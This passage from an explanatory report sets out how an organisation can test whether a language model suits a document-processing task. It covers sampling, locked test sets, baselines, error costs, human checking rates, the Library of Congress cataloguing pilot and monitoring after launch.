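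The report's examples of success are more useful here than its headline. Some of the largest savings came from office work that companies had paid outside firms to do, including document processing, where reported savings were $2 million to $10 million a year. These companies already have a baseline because they know what they were paying the outside firm. The report also found that companies spent much more of their budgets on sales and marketing, where results are easier to show to a board. This preference fits the theories of Abrahamson and of DiMaggio and Powell.

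### Low returns during a period of learning

Low early returns don't necessarily mean that companies chose badly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) describes how American factories adopted electricity. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build cheaper single-storey factories.

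In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) give an accounting reason for the delay. A company that adopts a new technology also spends money on training staff and redesigning work. This spending appears in its accounts immediately, but the knowledge it produces mostly does not, so measured productivity first falls and later rises. The hospital pays for labelling test letters and rewriting procedures in the first year, but the benefit might come later, when wards start to receive monthly counts of falls and act on them.

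There is some evidence for this pattern with AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, with losses concentrated in older businesses. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this may partly reflect the disappearance of firms that had adopted it badly. The data also predate ChatGPT, and industrial AI requires changes to machinery that sorting letters does not.

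If learning explains the low returns, companies that have used AI longer should do better than recent adopters. McKinsey's figure stayed flat at 37%, but that doesn't settle the question, because new users with no results yet could be offsetting improvement among the older ones. A survey that followed the same companies for several years would be more informative.

The learning argument is a much weaker defence of a particular tool that nobody tested. A hospital may need years to change how it responds to complaints, but it can find out in a few days whether a model can recognise a complaint about a fall. At the VA, checking the model's contract values against the public database would have taken less time than writing the program.

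## How can an organisation test whether a language model fits its task?

Testing a language model on the hospital's letters takes nine steps, and the first four come before anyone runs the model:

1. Name the decision that the output will serve.
2. Write a definition of each category or field.
3. Have two people label a random sample without seeing any model's output.
4. Lock away part of the sample.
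5. Run cheap baselines: a keyword list, BM25, a small classifier and the present process.
6. Score every method by category.
7. Put a price on each kind of error.
8. Apply a stopping rule written in advance.
9. Keep sampling after launch.

People who have already seen fluent output can easily adjust the definitions, or the score they would accept, to suit it.

### The decision and the definitions

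If the hospital wants a monthly count of falls on each ward, it can tolerate some wrong labels and correct the total from a hand-labelled sample. But if a pharmacist is going to investigate every reported medication error, any letter the model misses will go uninvestigated. *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026) reports a similar distinction from a Library of Congress employee, who said that many errors might not matter in material the library would otherwise never process, but that its reputation depends on being right where it is the only authoritative source.

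Fang and colleagues asked a language model to rate from 0 to 2 how specific students' study goals were, without defining "specific". On ten conversations, the model's agreement with experts was 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. It disagreed with the experts on seven and gave the higher score each time. Its written reasons showed that it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable. Revising the prompt raised the agreement to 0.89, apparently on the same ten conversations, so some of the gain may be luck.

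Someone also has to decide which documents the model will read. A cancer researcher working with Sivaraman and colleagues found that many notes came from hospital stays and didn't help answer her question. Choosing the right notes took hours of discussion between clinicians and technical staff. Another team wanted to know whether a doctor had recommended treatment without surgery, but the model mixed evidence-based recommendations with the preferences of doctors and patients. The team fixed this by having the model record the type of recommendation.

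### Two people and a random sample

The labellers should not see the model's answers, because seeing them can bias the labels and inflate the model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Suggestions from a language model did not make them faster, but moved their labels towards the model's. Measured against these labels, the model's F1 on some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had worked alone.

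How often the two people agree indicates how well any model can be expected to score. In *Generative AI for Research Data Processing*, Mitra, de Vos and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that is now obsolete, assign one of 311 industry codes to projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best-matched pair of human raters agreed on 60% of the 63 projects they both coded, and the model agreed with its closest rater on 53%. Mitra and colleagues call the model broadly comparable to a person, which may be true, but with so few projects the 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The codes look like the bigger problem. One rater filed a 3D printer under electronic components and the model under industrial machinery, and both choices are defensible. An organisation that sees this in its first hundred documents should merge or redefine the categories before it tests any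 model.

The sample should be random because precision depends on how common a category is. Suppose a model catches 90% of the letters about falls and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half of the test letters are about falls, 90% of its flags are right. But only 2% of the letters in the hospital's box are about falls, so 1,000 letters contain 20 about falls. The model flags 18 of these and 98 others, so only 16% of its flags are right. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that look for invented references in papers, gives a real example. The best independent checker it tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been replaced. If 2% of references were invented, only about 16% of that checker's flags would be right.

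Fang and colleagues recommend a balanced sample, so that the common categories don't dominate the score. This measures recall on each category efficiently, but the hospital would have to reweight the results to each category's real frequency before calculating precision.

### How many documents to label

Only the relevant documents in a sample provide information about recall. Rearranging the formula for a 95% margin shows that, to measure a recall of 90% to within 5 points, the hospital needs

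n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138 relevant documents

If 7.3% of the documents are relevant, as in Redgrave's sample, a random sample needs about 1,900 documents to include 138 relevant ones. At three minutes per document, two people who each label the whole sample would need 190 hours in total. Only 2% of a hospital's letters are about falls, so the same precision would take about 4,100 of its 10,000 letters, even after correcting for sampling such a large share of them. A law firm with a million documents can justify a sample of that size, but the hospital would do better to accept a wider margin. A margin of 10 points takes about a quarter as many relevant documents.

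When a category is rare, reading a random sample of the letters the model rejected gives only a rough estimate of how many it missed. In the earlier example, the model flagged 288 letters as being about falls and missed ten. A random 1,000 of the 9,712 unflagged letters would probably contain about one of the ten. If staff found one, the model could have missed anywhere from one to more than 50 letters, which would put its recall between 78% and nearly 100%. Staff can improve their chances of finding missed letters by sampling more heavily from rejected letters that contain words such as "slipped" or "floor", as long as every rejected letter still has a known chance of selection.

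### The locked part and the baselines

Few of the studies that Lai and colleagues reviewed reported locking their test documents before improving the prompts. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10% to 20% of the labelled documents to write and revise prompts freely, 40% to 60% to choose between the finished prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% to run the winning prompt once. The score from that final run is the one they suggest reporting.

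These proportions work for common categories. But if the locked part alone needs 1,900 documents, the labelled set would have to contain at least 6,300. An organisation could label fewer documents by developing the prompts on a few hundred, which need not be randomly chosen, and locking nearly all of the random sample.

Every baseline should run on the same locked documents. One baseline can be a keyword list, which takes an afternoon to write. Another can be a small classifier trained on the development labels, though on price alone it may need around a million documents to repay its setup cost. The present process should also be scored, by judges who don't know whose answers they are judging. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* describes a test of this kind inside six systematic reviews that were already under way. The test compared the usual process with one in which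 a person verified what a Claude model had extracted, and the people who settled the differences did not know which process had produced which answer.

In some cases nobody reads the documents now. The present cost per document is then the share of documents that matter multiplied by the loss from missing one. If 5% matter and each miss costs $40, that comes to $2.00 per document, and a new process that costs more isn't worth having.

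### Scores and prices

Scores for each category should separate wrong answers from missing ones, since wrong ones are harder to notice. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* reports an average accuracy of 73% for AI data extraction in health economics reviews. About a quarter of the extracted cost figures were wrong, whereas the larger problem for patients' characteristics was missing values (18%).

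The measured error rate also depends on who counts the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have overlooked errors, or the reviewer may have counted trivial ones. In another study it cites, changing the criterion lowered one automated judge's error rate on the same 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. The hospital therefore has to write down what counts as an error before the count begins.

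The next step is to estimate the cost of an error. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines the price of an error as the amount the organisation would pay to avoid one, and estimates it for a wrong medical diagnosis. The average malpractice payout is about $500,000, and two-thirds of claims involve a real error. A doctor faces a claim about once in 100,000 diagnoses, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a claim is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or one in 1,500, and the price of an error is $500,000 / 1,500, or $333.

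That estimate counts only what doctors and their insurers pay. Most patients harmed by a wrong diagnosis never sue, so a hospital that also counts harm to patients should use a much higher figure. The method is still useful because it breaks a vague worry into quantities that people can look up or argue about. Zellinger and Thomson also recommend repeating the comparison at different prices, since the best choice often stays the same over a wide range.

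### Three designs

Suppose that processing a document by hand costs h, running the model on it costs c, and having a person check the model's output costs v. Each error causes a loss of L. The error rates are eH for people, eM for the model and eR for the model's output after a person has checked it. The cost per document is then:

| Design | Cost per document |
|---|---|
| People alone | h + eH × L |
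| Model alone | c + eM × L |
| Model with every output checked | c + v + eR × L |

Let h be $3, c $0.02 and v $1.20, with error rates of 2% for people, 10% for the model and 3% after checking.

| Loss per error | People alone | Model alone | Model, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3.10 | **$0.52** | $1.37 |
| $40 | $3.80 | $4.02 | **$2.42** |
| $400 | **$11.00** | $40.02 | $13.22 |

Checking the model's output costs $1.20 per document and removes seven errors per hundred documents. If an error costs $5, checking saves only 35 cents per document, so running the model alone is cheaper. If an error costs $40, checking saves $2.80 per document, which more than covers its cost. People working without the model make one fewer error per hundred documents than the checked model does, but cost $1.78 more per document. The model alone is therefore cheapest when an error costs less than about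 $17, checking every document is cheapest from there up to $178, and people working without the model are cheapest above that. The hospital only needs to know which of these three ranges the cost of a missed medication error falls in, not the exact figure.

A test can be small if it only has to choose a design. With 500 labelled letters, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. At $40 per error, running the model alone would then cost between about $3 and $5 per letter. Even the lower figure is above the $2.42 for checking, so 500 letters would usually be enough to rule out running the model alone.

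The model's price rarely matters much. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, got 82.5% of the answers right on tasks like those people are paid to do in online experiments, at under 25 cents per task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 78% right for 3 cents. The stronger models cost at most 22 cents more per task and made 4.5 fewer errors per hundred tasks, so they are the better buy once an error costs more than about $5. Zellinger and Thomson likewise advise organisations to use the most powerful model available for most meaningful work.

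### How well people check a model's work

The 3% error rate after checking assumes that reviewers catch 70% of the model's errors and never make a right answer wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how realistic this is by having 2,784 people recruited online check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the figures so that they could plant errors. The table gives the share of each kind of error that people caught. The last two columns apply these rates to the example, in which the model gets 10% of answers wrong and each error costs $40.

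| Planted error | Caught | Error rate after checking | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 1.8% | $1.94 |
| Figure from the wrong year or row | 77% | 2.3% | $2.14 |
| Figure that breaks a rule shown on the screen | 31% | 6.9% | $3.98 |

People were good at comparing a number with a table but poor at noticing when it was the wrong kind of number, even with the rules in front of them. If they catch 31% of errors, having them check everything is never the cheapest option. The cheapest option is to run the model alone if an error costs less than $37, and otherwise to have people do the job themselves.

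Reviewers also reject correct answers. One of the figures was correct, but only 21% of people accepted it. Recognising that it was correct required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. When 90 out of 100 documents are already correct, a reviewer who introduces errors into 2% of those adds 1.8 percentage points to the error rate.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no difference, and neither did the quality of the first three figures they saw, so early mistakes did not make them more careful. Requiring reviewers to type in the correct value made them reject fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, and left overall accuracy about the same. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Hospital staff who know the definitions would probably do better than people recruited online. But more than half of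 the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and reviewers may pay less attention when nine in ten are right.

The cost of checking also varies. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction with human review took just under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than by hand. The model took only 27 seconds of that, so checking cost a little under 40% as much as doing the work, close to the figure in the example. Other tests found smaller savings. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot with two medical researchers, in which the average task took 83 seconds with the model's output and 114 without. In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, the times were 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without, and the difference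 could be due to chance. If checking costs 80% as much as doing the work, as it did in that trial, v is $2.40, and checking everything is the cheapest design only when an error costs between $34 and $58.

In the pilot, people were also more accurate with the model's output (85%) than without it (80%). Where that holds, having people work alone is never the cheapest design unless checking the output costs as much as doing the work. The hospital can find out whether it holds for its own reviewers by giving them some letters with known answers and planted errors, as Beck and colleagues did.

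### Checking only some of the output

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 checks that a model made on 200 real applications. On average, 76% needed no human intervention, either because they were right or because the mistake was obvious, such as a misplaced digit. The study classified the checks after the model had made them, so a working system would still need a way to identify the 24% that a person should review.

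Suppose the signal is good and the 24% contain 80% of the errors. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see and each missed error costs $40, the cost is $0.02 + 0.24 × $1.20 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) × $40, or $2.07, compared with $2.42 for checking everything. If the signal is useless, the 24% contain only 24% of the errors and the cost is $3.64. If each missed error costs $400, checking everything is cheaper even with the good signal.

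*DATUM* (2026) makes a similar comparison for errors that cost up to 200 times as much as a review. It keeps the cost of full review constant however much an error costs, which assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If 3% of items still contained an error after review, and each error cost as much as 200 reviews, those errors would add six times the cost of the review itself. Partial automation would then compare better with full review, at least where reviewers miss many errors.

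### Stopping rules and the Library of Congress pilot

Fang and colleagues advise setting the target before labelling begins and basing it on what the labels are for. People then know when to stop rewriting the prompt, instead of continuing until the score on the development documents looks good. A project also needs a rule for when to abandon the model. The hospital might do so if, on the locked letters, every design that uses the model costs more than the present process, or if the model misses more than 5% of medication errors. To allow for chance, the hospital should apply the rule to the unfavourable end of the margin of error.

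In August 2022, the Library of Congress began a project to find out whether machine learning could write good catalogue records at scale for its backlog of uncatalogued e-books. The initial budget was $250,000, according to Schumann and colleagues. The project's two leaders, Abigail Potter and Caroline Saccucci, discuss it in the interview *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024). The team started with about 23,000 e-books that already had records, used those records as the reference standard, and set a threshold of 95% F1.

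Only one field passed, the Library's own control number, though Potter had at first thought of the task as "low hanging fruit". Language models reached 90% on some fields but 26% on subject headings. Cataloguers choose these from about 450,000 subjects, and half of the subject terms in the training records appeared only once. Some mismatches were probably acceptable headings that the original cataloguer had not chosen, so 26% may understate how useful the suggestions were.

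The Library concluded that no tool was good enough to run unattended, which Saccucci says the team had expected. So it developed prototypes that suggest terms for cataloguers to accept or reject, and about a dozen cataloguers tested them. The threshold was the same for every field, although a wrong identifier and a debatable subject heading do different amounts of harm. Separate thresholds would let the Library stop checking some fields before others.

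### Sampling after launch

The documents change over time and the model may too, so staff can check it each month by labelling 50 random letters before seeing the model's labels. If the model's error rate is 10%, they will find about five errors. If they investigate whenever they find ten or more, they will have a false alarm about once in 40 months. If the error rate doubles to 20%, they will have a 56% chance of noticing in any given month. The 50 letters must include some that the model rejected and some that no reviewer would normally see.

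Rerunning the model on the original locked letters shows whether the model has changed. If its score on those letters holds steady while the monthly score falls, patients are probably writing about something new, and the definitions may need another sentence.

### Testing a technology that moves quickly

Models may change before a test ends, but an organisation can reuse its labelled documents to test the new ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT halfway through the first phase of the Library of Congress' pilot, and the team had to add language models in the second. The Library's *Exploring Computational Description* lists this among the project's lessons: with benchmark datasets in place, staff can test new tools as companies release them. Later tests included GPT models and open models from Mistral. According to *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*, accuracy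 reached as much as 99% on titles and authors but stayed below 50% on subject and genre, which newer models had not solved.

Labelling the hospital's 1,900 letters took 190 hours, but it only had to be done once. Running another model on them costs about 1,900 × $0.02, or $38, and a program can score the results the same day. The results may change whether people need to check the output, as well as which model the hospital uses. If each error costs $40 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, a $1.20 check costs more than it saves once the model's error rate falls below 4.3%. An organisation that never reruns its test could keep paying people to check output that no longer needs checking.

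If the hospital tries 20 models on the same locked letters and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, just as it is with 20 prompts. The hospital can confirm its choice on fresh letters from the monthly samples, which add up to 1,800 after three years, nearly as many as the original sample.
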